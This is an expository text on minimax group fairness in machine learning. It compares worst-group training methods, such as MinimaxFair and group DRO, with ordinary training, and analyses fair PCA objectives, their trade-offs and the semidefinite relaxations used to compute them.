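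The gap of about six points probably overstates how much error is added by requiring equal error rates. If the groups did not overlap, raising the minimax model's error for the better-served groups would give every group an error of 32.5%. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the equal-error method, the heuristic learner or the overlap between groups.

A cleaner comparison uses data on bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. Both models were linear regressions, which the learner can solve exactly, and the equal-error method happened not to need negative weights. The two models had the same errors in spring and summer, but requiring equal errors raised those in autumn and winter to the level of the highest group.

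Diana and colleagues also used linear regression to predict violent crime rates in US communities, grouped by their largest racial group. Ordinary training gave the highest error for communities where that group was Black. The paper reports an initial mean squared error of 0.3 for these communities, which is probably a misprint for 0.03, since the outcome runs from 0 to 1 and guessing 0.5 for every community would give an error of at most 0.25. MinimaxFair reduced the highest group error to just under 0.02 and nearly equalised the errors of three groups.

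Diana and colleagues also measured how capping false positive rates affects overall error on COMPAS. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. A cap of 5% for every group raised the overall error to 39%, and a cap of zero raised it to 44%. A tool that flags nobody meets a cap of zero, and its errors are the people with a new arrest. With a cap of 5%, the tool is therefore only about five points more accurate than one that never flags anyone. The 44% is close to the base rate in ProPublica's original file (45.1%) and well above the corrected rate (36.2%), so the data probably include the extra recidivists that Barenstein found.

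Diana and colleagues held back a quarter of each of two larger data sets for testing. On the bicycle data, errors hardly changed between the training and held-out data. On the network connection data, the highest group error was 0.22% in training and 0.29% on the held-out data. These are good results, but the bicycle groups have a few thousand members each, and neither data set involves decisions about people.

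### Large and small gains

Martinez and colleagues compared minimax training with ordinary training and with balanced training, which samples every group equally often. The table shows the worst group's error, averaged over five splits of the data. For credit risk, it shows the higher of the two sexes' average errors.

| Prediction | Groups | Ordinary | Balanced | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | Age, ethnicity and outcome | 81.0% | 33.2% | 27.4% |
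| Income | Sex | 19.5% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Income | Sex and ethnicity | 19.4% | 19.5% | 19.4% |
| Credit risk | Sex | 29.3% | 29.1% | 28.4% |

Training for the worst-off group helps a great deal for intensive care and hardly at all elsewhere. For credit risk, each sex's error varied by about three to seven points between splits of the data, so a one-point difference means little.

The intensive care groups are unusual because they depend on whether the patient died. For patients who died, the group error is the false negative rate, the share of deaths the model failed to predict. Ordinary training did poorly on these patients because survival was much more common. Minimax training correctly predicted many more of the deaths but raised the average error over all patients from 10.5% to 23.8%. Balanced training achieved most of the same gain.

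The fourth data set contains photographs of seven types of skin lesion. Martinez and colleagues found no significant discrimination by age or race under ordinary training, so they used the diagnosis as the group. They measured error with the Brier score, a squared error that runs from 0 to 2. The worst group's score fell from 1.38 with ordinary training to 0.64 with balanced training and 0.56 with minimax training, while the average error over all photographs rose from 0.31 to 0.49. Both large gains occurred where the groups depended on the outcome.

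### Why ordinary training can already be minimax

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, explain this pattern with a theorem. Ordinary training already achieves the lowest possible worst-group error if two conditions hold:

- Some model in the class can work out every person's group from their features. This is automatic if the group is itself a feature.
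- The class contains every combination of its models that uses one model for a chosen set of people and another model for everyone else.

Decision trees without a depth limit meet the second condition, because a tree can split people by group and then use different splits within each group. Large neural networks are also flexible enough, but linear models usually are not.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose ordinary training produces a model h, but another model f in the class has a lower error for group k. The class then also contains a model that uses f for group k and h for everyone else. This combined model has a lower error than h in group k and the same error elsewhere, so its average error is lower. But h has the lowest average error in the class, so no such f exists. Ordinary training therefore has the lowest attainable error in every group, including the worst-off one.

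The earlier example with three models shows what the second condition adds. Model 1 had errors of 10% for group A and 30% for group B, while model 2 had 18% and 24%. A class that met both conditions would also contain a model that applies model 1 to group A and model 2 to group B, with errors of 10% and 24%. With 80% of people in group A, its average error is 12.8%, compared with 14% for model 1. Ordinary training would choose this model, and its worst-group error would match model 2's. The groups conflicted in the earlier example only because no available model could apply a different rule to each group.

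The theorem concerns training error and does not show that the worst group's error is low. The easiest way to meet the first condition is to use a person's group as an input, which may be illegal. If the other features identify only part of a group with certainty, the theorem's guarantee covers only that part.

The first condition also fails when the groups depend on the outcome, because a model could recover such groups from the features only if it could already predict without error which patients will die. Singh and colleagues say this explains the large gains that Martinez and colleagues found.

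### Tests on 36 data sets

Singh and colleagues compared ordinary training with MinimaxFair on 36 data sets, using five types of model and including the group as a feature. They tested whether they could rule out ordinary training doing worse than MinimaxFair on the worst group by as much as one percentage point of accuracy or 0.01 of log-loss, because a standard significance test cannot show that two methods perform equally well. The table gives the p-values on new data, where a value below 0.05 rules out a difference that large.

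| Model | Accuracy | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0004 | 0.79 |
| Linear support vector classifier | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Decision tree, up to 8 levels | below 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Random forest | below 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Neural network | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Ordinary training passed on accuracy with every type of model, including the two linear ones. The theorem does not cover those two, so it cannot fully explain this result. MinimaxFair's failure to always find the best model is another likely reason. Singh and colleagues note that some of its neural networks had much lower worst-group accuracy than those from ordinary training, and they ran it for only 200 rounds on neural networks, versus up to 10,000 on other models. They could not show that the two methods were equivalent on new data for any type of model.

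On log-loss, logistic regression clearly failed the test, as the theory suggests a simple model would. Limiting decision trees to two levels also meant that the training data no longer ruled out a one-point loss of accuracy (p = 0.14), but with a limit of four or eight levels the data still ruled it out.

The p-values somewhat overstate the evidence because their calculation assumes that the 36 data sets are independent, when 24 of them come from one census survey in four states. Singh and colleagues found similar results for random forests and neural networks in a smaller set of tests that did not include group membership as a feature.

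### Groups that depend on the outcome

OxonFair is an open-source toolkit that leaves a trained model unchanged and uses held-out data to set a separate decision threshold for each group. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) accept Singh and colleagues' conclusion for flexible models and test the exception. (Chris Russell is an author of both papers.) They predicted income from census data with gradient boosting and divided people into four groups by sex and actual income. The table shows the errors on new data.

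| Method | Worst-group error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.4% | 13.4% |
| Minimax training | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| Ordinary training, OxonFair thresholds | 19.5% | 15.4% |

Minimax training nearly halved the worst group's error, but adjusting the thresholds did better on both measures. This makes sense because these four groups' errors are the false positive and false negative rates for each sex, which the thresholds control directly. A designer who is allowed to use group thresholds might therefore not need minimax training even here, though this result comes from a single data set.

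False negatives matter especially in emergency departments, where staff may send a sick patient home because of one. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes models that minimise the highest false negative rate in any subgroup. The researchers also maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, to avoid overcrowding the department with needless admissions.

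### The chest X-ray benchmark

Medical images are a hard test for all these methods because the networks are large and some patient groups are small. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on two public collections of chest X-rays. The alternatives included balanced training, a separate model for each group, four methods designed to equalise odds, and three designed to help the worst-off group, such as group DRO. The networks predicted a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any disease. The study grouped patients by race and ethnicity, sex or age.

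No method did significantly better than balanced training for the worst group on any measure. Balanced training sometimes beat ordinary training and separate models. Two of the three worst-group methods give more weight to examples the network predicts badly, without using group labels. These two methods seemed to make performance worse, and their scores were less well calibrated.

The methods for equalised odds could close the gaps between groups only with a strong penalty on inequality, and the networks then ranked patients less accurately in every group.

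The labels were another problem because a rule-based program had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and in one of the collections its F1 score for "no finding" was only 54.3%. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100%.) If the program makes more mistakes for some groups than others, the group with the highest measured error may not be the one for which the network performs worst.

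Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO greatly reduced worst-group error on photographs of birds. Their groups combined the background with the type of bird, which was also the label, so their large gains fit the same exception as the intensive care results and do not conflict with the results above.

In the experiments of *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026), minimax training gave fairer results than ordinary uniform sampling on all six measures tested, including equalised odds and equal opportunity. These measures differ from worst-group error, so the result does not contradict the chest X-ray study.

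### Limits on the ratio between group errors

Even the best training method cannot remove error that comes from missing information. *No-Free-Fairness* uses this to limit how equal group errors can be in relative terms. Suppose group B makes up a share p of the population, and no rule can bring its error below m. Let r be everyone else's error divided by group B's. The overall error is then at least

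m × (p + (1 − p) × r).

This bound follows from averaging the two groups' errors and is slightly stronger than the one in the paper. Suppose group B is 20% of the population and its lowest attainable error is 24%, while everyone else's is 10%. Equal errors mean r = 1, so the overall error must be at least 24%. If everyone else's error may stay at 10%, r is about 0.42 and the overall error can be as low as 12.8%. The minimax objective allows unequal errors, so it avoids the extra error, but neither criterion can bring group B's error below 24% without more informative features.

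The paper also considers problems without noise, where a perfect rule exists. It proves that for any training algorithm, there is some such problem where the expected ratio of the groups' errors is at least one quarter. The ratio's denominator has a minimum value to avoid division by zero. This bound alone does not rule out equal errors, which would give a ratio of 1, although the paper presents it as evidence that finite data make unequal errors unavoidable.

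If no model in the class can represent an accurate rule for some group, more data will not close the gap. Organisations often prefer a short points system or a shallow tree because people can understand it, but such a model may be unable to fit every group well at once. In that case, minimax training can still make a difference, because the designer has to choose which group the model fits better.

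### Scarce data

Minimax training should also help more when a group has few examples, because a low training error then guarantees little about error on new data. But scarcity makes the method harder to use. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and four other methods on small image data sets with a strong misleading shortcut. Unlike many earlier studies, theirs kept the smallest groups rare in the validation data too. With so few examples, they could not reliably choose between models or tune the methods.

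Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO. The most consistent one adds edited copies of the training images to train the network to ignore the shortcut. Group DRO may have been at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender applied it to a network that had already learned the shortcut, instead of using it from the start as usual.

In medicine, groups can also be defined by which data are available. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) treats each combination of medical tests as a group and applies group DRO, because doctors may order different combinations in future. The theorem of Singh and colleagues implies that a flexible model with enough patients for every combination would gain little from group DRO, since the test results reveal the group. Group DRO is more likely to help with rare combinations.

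### Wrong groups and unknown groups

All these methods depend on someone choosing the groups, and the obvious choice may be wrong. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) starts from a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Resampling the data by sex had not helped. The model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in women and men. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

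In four data sets of images and text, Alloula and colleagues made a misleading attribute match the label for 95% of one group and 80% of another. They trained models with group DRO and three other methods, dividing the same data into groups in up to 15 ways. Some divisions gave worse results than ordinary training. Sometimes the best way to improve fairness between two groups was to train with a different set of groups. A gap between women and men is therefore not enough reason to divide the training data by sex.

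If nobody has recorded the relevant groups, researchers can try to find them from a model's mistakes. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, train a network, separate the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong, and train a new branch of the network for each set. They can repeat this several times. The idea is that a network learns an easy shortcut first, so its early mistakes are mostly examples where the shortcut fails.

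They calculate how well this should work. Suppose the shortcut gives the right label for a share ρ of examples, and the network departs from the shortcut with probability ε. The share of its mistakes that come from the minority, where the shortcut fails, is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)).

With ρ = 95%, the minority makes up 5% of the data. It accounts for about 72% of the mistakes if the network departs from the shortcut 2% of the time (ε = 2%), but only about 32% if ε is 10%. The method therefore works best when the network follows the shortcut almost perfectly. In the experiments, it sent 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men to the branches for difficult examples, but only 47% of the corresponding minority in a set of skin images.

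Worst-group error is higher when the groups aren't known in training. In results that Garg and colleagues collected from earlier papers, group DRO with known groups had a worst-group error of 9.3% for birds and 10.7% for hair colour. A method that instead gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong had errors of 13.3% and 18.9%, and it still needed group labels for tuning.

Hidden groups also may not match the groups that matter legally or to the public. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) therefore uses separately defined intersectional groups to audit a model trained on hidden groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* warns that improving the worst case does not guarantee smaller gaps between demographic groups and can noticeably reduce overall accuracy.

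## What should be balanced between groups when data are reduced to fewer dimensions?

A flexible classifier can apply a different rule to each group, which is why ordinary training often does as well for the worst-off group as minimax training. PCA instead projects everyone's data onto the same d directions, so choosing a direction that suits one group leaves one fewer to choose for another.

Samadi and colleagues found that PCA gave higher reconstruction error for women's faces than for men's in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs. According to *Analysis of Trade-offs in Fair Principal Component Analysis Based on Multi-objective Optimization* (2020), the collection has 2,962 images of women and 10,270 of men, each with 1,764 pixels. When PCA reduced these to 20 dimensions, the gap in error was up to about 10%. The gap remained in 20 samples of 1,000 faces drawn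 with men and women equally likely, so the larger share of men in the collection (78%) does not fully explain it.

The gap between women and men looks much larger in marginal loss, which is a group's error minus the error it would have under its own best projection. In *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness*, Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues (2020) put women's marginal loss at about five to ten times men's. They infer that differences in marginal loss are a primary source of the bias, and that a fair method should equalise marginal loss instead of error.

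The ratio of marginal losses does not show where the error gap comes from. Suppose the lowest possible errors, with a separate projection for each sex, are 50 for men and 53 for women, and a shared projection raises them to 50.4 and 55 (all four figures are invented). Women's error is then 9% higher than men's, and their marginal loss is five times as large (2 compared with 0.4). But 3 of the 4.6 points between their errors would remain with separate projections. The ratio probably also depends on group size, since the directions that suit 78% of the images dominate the pooled data. The test with equal sampling does not settle this, because it compared errors, not marginal losses.

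Samadi and colleagues argue that describing one group less faithfully than another can be a harm in itself, even though a poor reconstruction does not directly deny anyone a loan or bail. Scientists also routinely use PCA as a first step, so later analyses may start from data that have lost more information about one group than another. A separate projection for each group would reduce every group's marginal loss to zero, but Samadi and colleagues do not pursue this option because using different models for different groups raises legal and ethical concerns. Separate projections would also put the groups in different coordinates, making their members hard to compare.

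### Three objectives

Let errₖ(P) be the average reconstruction error of group k under a projection P onto d directions, and let varₖ(P) be the variance that P keeps for that group. A designer who wants to protect the worst-served group could choose P in three ways:

- Minimise the worst error, maxₖ errₖ(P).
- Maximise the smallest variance kept, minₖ varₖ(P).
- Minimise the worst marginal loss, maxₖ lossₖ(P).

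Low error and high retained variance are the same goal for a single group, but they can conflict when comparing groups because one group may have much more total variance than another.

An example that reduces two dimensions to one shows how much the three choices can differ. Two groups have the same means on two uncorrelated measurements, x and y. Group A has a variance of 5 along x and 1 along y, while group B has 2 along x and 3 along y. Let c be the squared cosine of the angle between the kept direction and the x axis, so c is 1 for the x axis and 0 for the y axis. Each group's variance along the kept direction is c times its variance along x plus (1 − c) times its variance along y.

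| Quantity | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance kept | 1 + 4c | 3 − c |
| Reconstruction error | 5 − 4c | 2 + c |
| Marginal loss | 4 − 4c | c |

If the groups have equal weight, the pooled variances are 3.5 along x and 2 along y, so ordinary PCA keeps x. In this example, each of the other objectives is optimized where its two expressions in the table are equal.

| Objective | c | Error, A / B | Variance kept, A / B | Marginal loss, A / B |
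|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled PCA | 1 | 1 / 3 | 5 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| Worst error | 0.6 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 3.4 / 2.4 | 1.6 / 0.6 |
| Smallest variance | 0.4 | 3.4 / 2.4 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 2.4 / 0.4 |
| Worst marginal loss | 0.8 | 1.8 / 2.8 | 4.2 / 2.2 | 0.8 / 0.8 |

The worst-error objective gives both groups an error of 2.6. Sharing a direction has raised A's error by 1.6 from its minimum of 1, but B's by only 0.6 from its minimum of 2. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026) note in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* that equal errors need not mean that groups are equally well represented, because the groups' lowest attainable errors may differ. Maximising the smallest variance is even worse for A. It keeps 0.4 more of B's variance than the marginal-loss solution does, but 1.6 less of A's.

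Tantipongpipat and colleagues also consider maximising the product of the variances, an objective economists call Nash social welfare. This is usually a compromise between maximising the total, as pooled PCA does, and maximising the minimum. In this example the product is (1 + 4c)(3 − c), which is highest at c = 1, so maximising it gives the same direction as pooled PCA.

### A large sacrifice for almost no gain

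Moving away from the marginal-loss solution noticeably helped group B in the example, but in other cases the worst-error and smallest-variance objectives can ruin one group's representation while barely changing the other's.

Suppose group A has a variance of 3 along x and 3.01 along y, while group B has 2 along x and none along y. Keeping x represents B perfectly and leaves A with an error of 3.01. Keeping y lowers A's error to 3 but removes everything that distinguishes B's members from one another. A has the higher error whichever direction is kept, so minimizing the worst group's error means keeping y. This lowers A's error by only 0.01 while raising B's from 0 to 2.

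The smallest-variance objective has the same weakness. If A has a variance of 10 along x and 2 along y, and B has 1 along x and 1.01 along y, then B keeps less variance than A along either axis. The objective therefore selects y, which raises B's retained variance by 0.01 and cuts A's from 10 to 2. In *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time*, Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila (2025) object that a group like A gets a poor reconstruction only because another group is hard to represent.

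Samadi et al. and Tantipongpipat et al. illustrate these problems with a group that has the same variance in every direction. All directions then score equally on the objective, so an algorithm could choose the damaging one for no gain. A tie-break on average error would fix that case, but not the near-ties in the two numerical examples. In both examples, minimising the worst marginal loss keeps a direction very close to x, and each group loses only about 0.01.

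### Why two groups lose the same amount

Samadi and colleagues proved that with two groups, a projection with the lowest worst marginal loss always gives both groups the same loss. Shen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization*, give a shorter proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose the optimal projection P gives group A a higher loss than group B.
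2. Losses change gradually as a projection turns, so A also has the higher loss under every projection close enough to P. Near P, the worst loss is simply A's loss.
3. P has the lowest worst loss, so no small turn away from P can reduce A's loss.
4. For a single group, some small turn always reduces the error unless the projection is already the best one for that group. P must therefore be A's own best projection, where A's loss is zero.
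5. B's loss is lower than A's, so it must be negative. But no projection can have a lower error than B's own best, so this is impossible.

The last step works because the lowest possible marginal loss is zero for both groups. The groups' reconstruction errors don't share a minimum in this way. In the example where B had no variance along y, A's error was at least 3 and B's at most 2, so no direction could make them equal.

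The theorem also rules out levelling down. No projection can improve on the optimum for one group without raising the other group's loss. A projection that lowered one group's loss and left the other's unchanged would have the same worst loss, so it would also be optimal, but with unequal losses, which the theorem excludes. With two groups, minimizing the worst loss gives the same projection as minimizing the loss when both groups' losses must be equal. In classification, by contrast, requiring equal errors can make every group worse off.

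Equal loss alone is not enough. If the data also include a third measurement, z, that does not vary in either group, a direction with a squared cosine of 2/3 to the x axis and 1/3 to the z axis gives both groups a loss of 1.67, more than twice the 0.8 that the best direction gives them.

Shen and colleagues explain the theorem with a plot of A's loss against B's, in which every projection is a point. When there are more than two measurements, the points fill a convex region, without dents or holes. Each group has a projection with zero loss, so the region touches both axes and must cross the diagonal, where the losses are equal. The optimum is the point on that stretch of the diagonal nearest the origin. With x, y and z, the region is a triangle with corners at (0, 1), (4, 0) and (5, 3), and the diagonal runs through it from (0.8, 0.8) to (1.67, 1.67).

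### Three or more groups

The argument only partly extends to three or more groups. It still shows that at least two groups must tie for the highest loss, because if one group alone had the highest loss, a small turn would reduce it. Matakos and colleagues prove this for a single kept direction. But once two groups are tied for the highest loss and any turn that lowers one group's loss raises the other's, the optimum is fixed, whatever the losses of the remaining groups.

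Suppose a group C, with a variance of 4 along x and 1 along y, joins groups A and B from the worked example. Its marginal loss is 3 − 3c. The optimum is still c = 0.8, where A and B each lose 0.8 and C loses 0.6. No direction gives all three groups the same loss, because A and C have equal losses only at c = 1, where both lose 0 and B loses 1.

Tantipongpipat and colleagues give an example with correlated measurements. At the optimum, two groups lose about 1.30 each and the third loses about 0.34. Again, no single direction makes all three losses equal. Matakos and colleagues therefore advise considering other criteria when parity between more than two groups is essential.

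In ordinary PCA, dropping the last direction from the best projection leaves the best projection with one fewer direction. Projections that minimise the worst marginal loss are not generally nested in this way, so dropping a direction to simplify a plot may upset the balance between groups. Matakos and colleagues restore nesting by choosing one direction at a time. At each step, they compare the variance each group keeps with the most it could have kept from what remains of its data. With two groups, both have the same loss at each step, but their marginal losses for the whole projection may differ.

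### Equal amounts and equal shares

Equal marginal losses can be different proportions of the variance each group could have kept. In the worked example, each group's best single direction would keep a variance of 5 for group A and 3 for group B, so a loss of 0.8 is 16% for A and 27% for B. Both groups lose the same share, about 24%, at c = 12/17 (about 0.71). This is the maximin relative improvement of Han and colleagues, with a baseline that keeps no variance.

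Equal amounts make sense if a squared unit of error matters equally in either group, as it might for pixel brightness. Equal shares make more sense if a small difference between members of a less varied group matters as much as a large difference in a more varied one. The choice of units also affects the result. Samadi and colleagues scaled every attribute in a credit dataset to the same variance because the attributes had no common unit.

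Marginal loss, like regret in classification, measures only how far a group's error exceeds the lowest it could attain. A group whose members vary in many directions can therefore have no marginal loss and still be poorly represented, and only keeping more directions would reduce its error.

### The instability of pooled PCA

A small change in the data can also abruptly change the projection that pooled PCA produces. Tantipongpipat and colleagues illustrate this with two groups that vary along different axes. Suppose that in one sample, group A has a variance of 5.1 along x and group B has a variance of 5 along y, with no other variation. Pooled PCA keeps x, which preserves all of A's variation and none of B's. If another sample from the same population reverses the two variances, PCA keeps y instead and preserves only B's variation.

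The result changes much less with a balanced objective. Minimising the worst marginal loss gives c = 0.505 in one sample and 0.495 in the other, and both groups always lose about 2.5. Neither group is ever represented well, but the result no longer depends on which group happened to vary slightly more in one sample.

### Fair PCA as hiding group membership

Some researchers use the name "fair PCA" for a different aim, which is to stop anyone from working out a person's group from the reduced data. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, define it through a classifier h that tries to guess the group. If Π(x) is a person's reduced data and z is their group, coded as 1 or −1, the reduction is fair up to a limit Δ if

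|P(h(Π(x), t) = 1 given z = 1) − P(h(Π(x), t) = 1 given z = −1)| ≤ Δ

for every threshold t. The two probabilities are the true and false positive rates of the guess, so a Δ of zero means that h does no better than chance. A fair reduction must meet the limit for every classifier in a chosen family, such as all linear ones.

Under this definition, if someone later applies a classifier from the same family to the data, its selection rates for the two groups can differ by at most Δ. If it selected the groups for a loan at very different rates, its decisions would reveal who belonged to which group. The guarantee concerns equal selection rates, which conflict with equalised odds when base rates differ.

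In *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) use a simpler condition: the two groups must have the same mean after projection. Their method finds the direction that separates the group means, discards it and runs ordinary PCA on what remains. With enough data, this completely hides group membership if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariances. For equal opportunity, they apply the method only to people with the positive outcome.

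Matching the groups' means does little to hide group membership if the groups differ in other ways. Kleindessner and colleagues reduced census income data from 97 features to ten and trained classifiers on the result. For a linear classifier, the gap in selection rates fell from 18 percentage points with ordinary PCA to 4 with their mean-matching method. For a more flexible classifier, it stayed at 16. They also propose a variant that brings the groups' covariances closer together, but for some data no projection can make them equal.

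Samadi and colleagues want to keep as much information as possible about each group. Kleindessner and colleagues call this aim "very different" from making the groups indistinguishable. In the worked example, the groups already have equal means, so the simple method of Kleindessner and colleagues is the same as ordinary PCA, and B loses 1. Olfat and Aswani also limit differences in variance. With a limit of zero, they would have to choose c = 0.4, where both groups keep a variance of 2.6. If the data were normally distributed, the groups would then be indistinguishable, but A would lose 2.4 and B only 0.4.

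If the means differed even slightly along x, matching them exactly would require dropping x, and A would lose 4. Discarding one direction out of hundreds usually loses far less. Hiding group membership suits data that will be used for a decision that should not depend on group. Balancing marginal loss is better for exploring data or studying differences between groups, but it does not guarantee anything about the error rates of a classifier that later uses the data, because a direction with little variance may still be important for prediction.

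### Searching for the worst-served group

Both kinds of fair PCA require group labels. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (KM and Jain, 2026) instead searches unlabelled data for the two-way split with the largest gap in marginal loss. Its algorithm starts with two small random groups and assigns everyone else one at a time. It then moves people between the groups whenever doing so widens the gap.

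They tested it on 2,000 records of students in higher education, reducing 36 features to nine dimensions. The search found groups of 1,258 and 742 students, with reported losses of 0.06 and 5.46. Whether students attended by day or in the evening contributed most to the difference, followed by their course. Gender and the order in which they had ranked their applications contributed less. An audit by gender alone could therefore miss most of a gap like this.

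The split is less certain than it appears from the figures. Over 30 runs from different starting groups, the resulting splits typically had an overlap of about 0.55 (1 means identical groups). Two random groups of 1,258 students would overlap by about 0.46, so if 0.55 refers to the larger group, the runs agreed only slightly more than chance. A search for the largest gap will also find one in data without meaningful groups, and running the same search on shuffled data would show how large a gap to expect from the search alone.

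The losses are doubtful too. KM and Jain define marginal loss in the usual way, but the formula in their algorithm measures the squared distance between a group's reconstruction under the shared projection and its reconstruction under its own best projection. In the worked example at c = 0.8, both groups have a marginal loss of 0.8, but this squared distance is 1.2 for group A and 4 for group B.

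Another of their results suggests that the reported losses are not marginal losses. When they split the students by attendance, a fairness correction lowered the two groups' losses from 2.20 and 1.06 to 0.13 each. Marginal losses cannot both fall, because pooled PCA already has the lowest average error of any projection with the same number of directions. The search may therefore have found the students whose best directions differ most from everyone else's, and these are not necessarily the students whose data lose the most.

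## Can a fair projection be computed, and what does it cost?

Ordinary PCA can be computed directly from the covariance matrix, a table of each measurement's variance and each pair's covariance. Samadi and colleagues found no similarly direct way to compute the projection with the lowest worst marginal loss. The worked example with groups A and B had only one angle to choose, but the face photographs have 1,764 pixels each, too many to find a good projection by trial and error.

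### Why the problem is not convex

A projection is a matrix P that turns each data point x into x̂. It leaves the d directions it keeps unchanged, so it has d eigenvalues of 1, and it removes all other directions, so its other eigenvalues are 0. Let Σₖ be the covariance matrix of group k, and let bₖ be the most variance that any d directions could keep for that group. The group's marginal loss is then

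lossₖ(P) = bₖ − tr(PΣₖ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each loss is a linear function of P, and the highest of several linear functions is convex, so the objective itself causes no difficulty.

A fair projection is difficult to compute because the set of projection matrices is not convex, meaning the average of two projections is not always a projection. For example, given two measurements x and y, one projection keeps only x and another keeps only y. Their average halves both measurements, so it is not a projection onto any line. Standard methods for convex problems therefore do not apply.

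Samadi and colleagues get around this by relaxing the requirement that P be a projection. They allow any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most d. These matrices form a convex set, and the problem becomes a semidefinite program, which existing software can solve. Every projection is still allowed, so the relaxed optimum is at least as good as the best projection. But the solution may have more than d nonzero eigenvalues and therefore use more than d dimensions.

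This can happen in the worked example, where group A has a variance of 5 along x and 1 along y, and group B has a variance of 2 along x and 3 along y. One relaxed solution has an eigenvalue of 0.8 for x and 0.2 for y. Both groups lose 0.8, as they do with the best single direction, but the solution uses two dimensions instead of one.

### Counting the extra dimensions

To limit the extra dimensions, Samadi and colleagues add a second step. They keep the relaxed solution's eigenvectors and choose its n eigenvalues again with a linear program. The program has n + 1 unknowns, the eigenvalues and the worst loss, so at least n + 1 constraints hold with equality at a corner of the feasible region. With two groups, only three constraints are not bounds keeping an eigenvalue between 0 and 1: one for each group's loss and one for the trace. At least n − 2 eigenvalues must then be exactly 0 or 1, so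 at most two lie strictly between. If any do, at most d − 1 eigenvalues can equal 1, because the sum is at most d. The solution therefore has at most d + 1 dimensions.

With k groups there are k + 1 such constraints, so up to k eigenvalues can lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the solution has at most d + k − 1 dimensions.

The extra dimension weakens the guarantee. The algorithm uses d + 1 dimensions to match the best result possible with d, but the best projection to d + 1 dimensions would do at least as well. In the worked example, two dimensions would preserve the data perfectly.

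Tantipongpipat and colleagues showed that two groups need no extra dimension. In their proof, they vary the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues and use the fact that a corner of a convex set is never the midpoint of two other points in the set. The two-dimensional solution above is not a corner, because it lies halfway between the matrix with rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) and the matrix with rows (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.2). Both matrices are true projections onto a single line, and both give each group a loss of 0.8.

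The general argument has four steps:

1. Take an optimal relaxed solution with s eigenvalues strictly between 0 and 1.
2. Change the solution only within the space spanned by those s eigenvectors. The change is a symmetric s × s matrix, which has s(s + 1)/2 independent entries.
3. Require the change to preserve the trace and the variance kept for all groups but one. This gives k equations.
4. If s(s + 1)/2 exceeds k, some nonzero change satisfies every equation. A small enough multiple of it can be either added or subtracted without pushing an eigenvalue outside the limits, so the solution is a midpoint and not a corner.

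At a corner, s(s + 1)/2 is therefore at most k. With two groups this allows only one eigenvalue in between, and the solution has at most d dimensions. For k groups, the number of extra dimensions is at most

⌊√(2k + 1/4) − 3/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Groups | Extra dimensions, Samadi and colleagues | Extra dimensions, Tantipongpipat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
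| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 |

The proof also gives an algorithm. It starts from any solution to the relaxed problem and finds a permitted change. It then moves along that change, in the direction that does not make the remaining group worse off, until another eigenvalue reaches 0 or 1, and repeats.

A designer with a strict limit of d dimensions can solve the relaxed problem for d − e dimensions, where e is the number of extra dimensions the solution may need. If the goal is to maximise the smallest variance kept for any group, the result is at least 1 − e/d of the best possible. For three groups and ten dimensions, that is 90%. The same guarantee is much less useful for marginal loss. If ten directions could keep a variance of 100 for a group and the best shared projection keeps 99, then keeping 90% of the 99 raises the group's loss from 1 to about 11. Tantipongpipat and colleagues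 give another rounding method that can have a better bound for this objective.

In practice the extra dimensions rarely appear. Tantipongpipat and colleagues divided credit records into four and then six groups by education and gender. Almost every solution had exactly d dimensions, and none had more than one extra.

### Three groups and many groups

Tantipongpipat and colleagues also show that, with only three groups, the relaxation's optimal value can be better than any actual projection achieves. Their example projects data with two measurements onto one direction.

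| | Variance along x | Variance along y | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The relaxed program can keep a variance of 7/4 for every group by treating x and y nearly equally. No single direction keeps more than 26/17, or about 1.53, for all three groups, and the direction that reaches this value is close to the x axis. Marginal loss has a similar gap. The relaxed optimum is 1.06, but the best single direction has a worst-group loss of 1.30.

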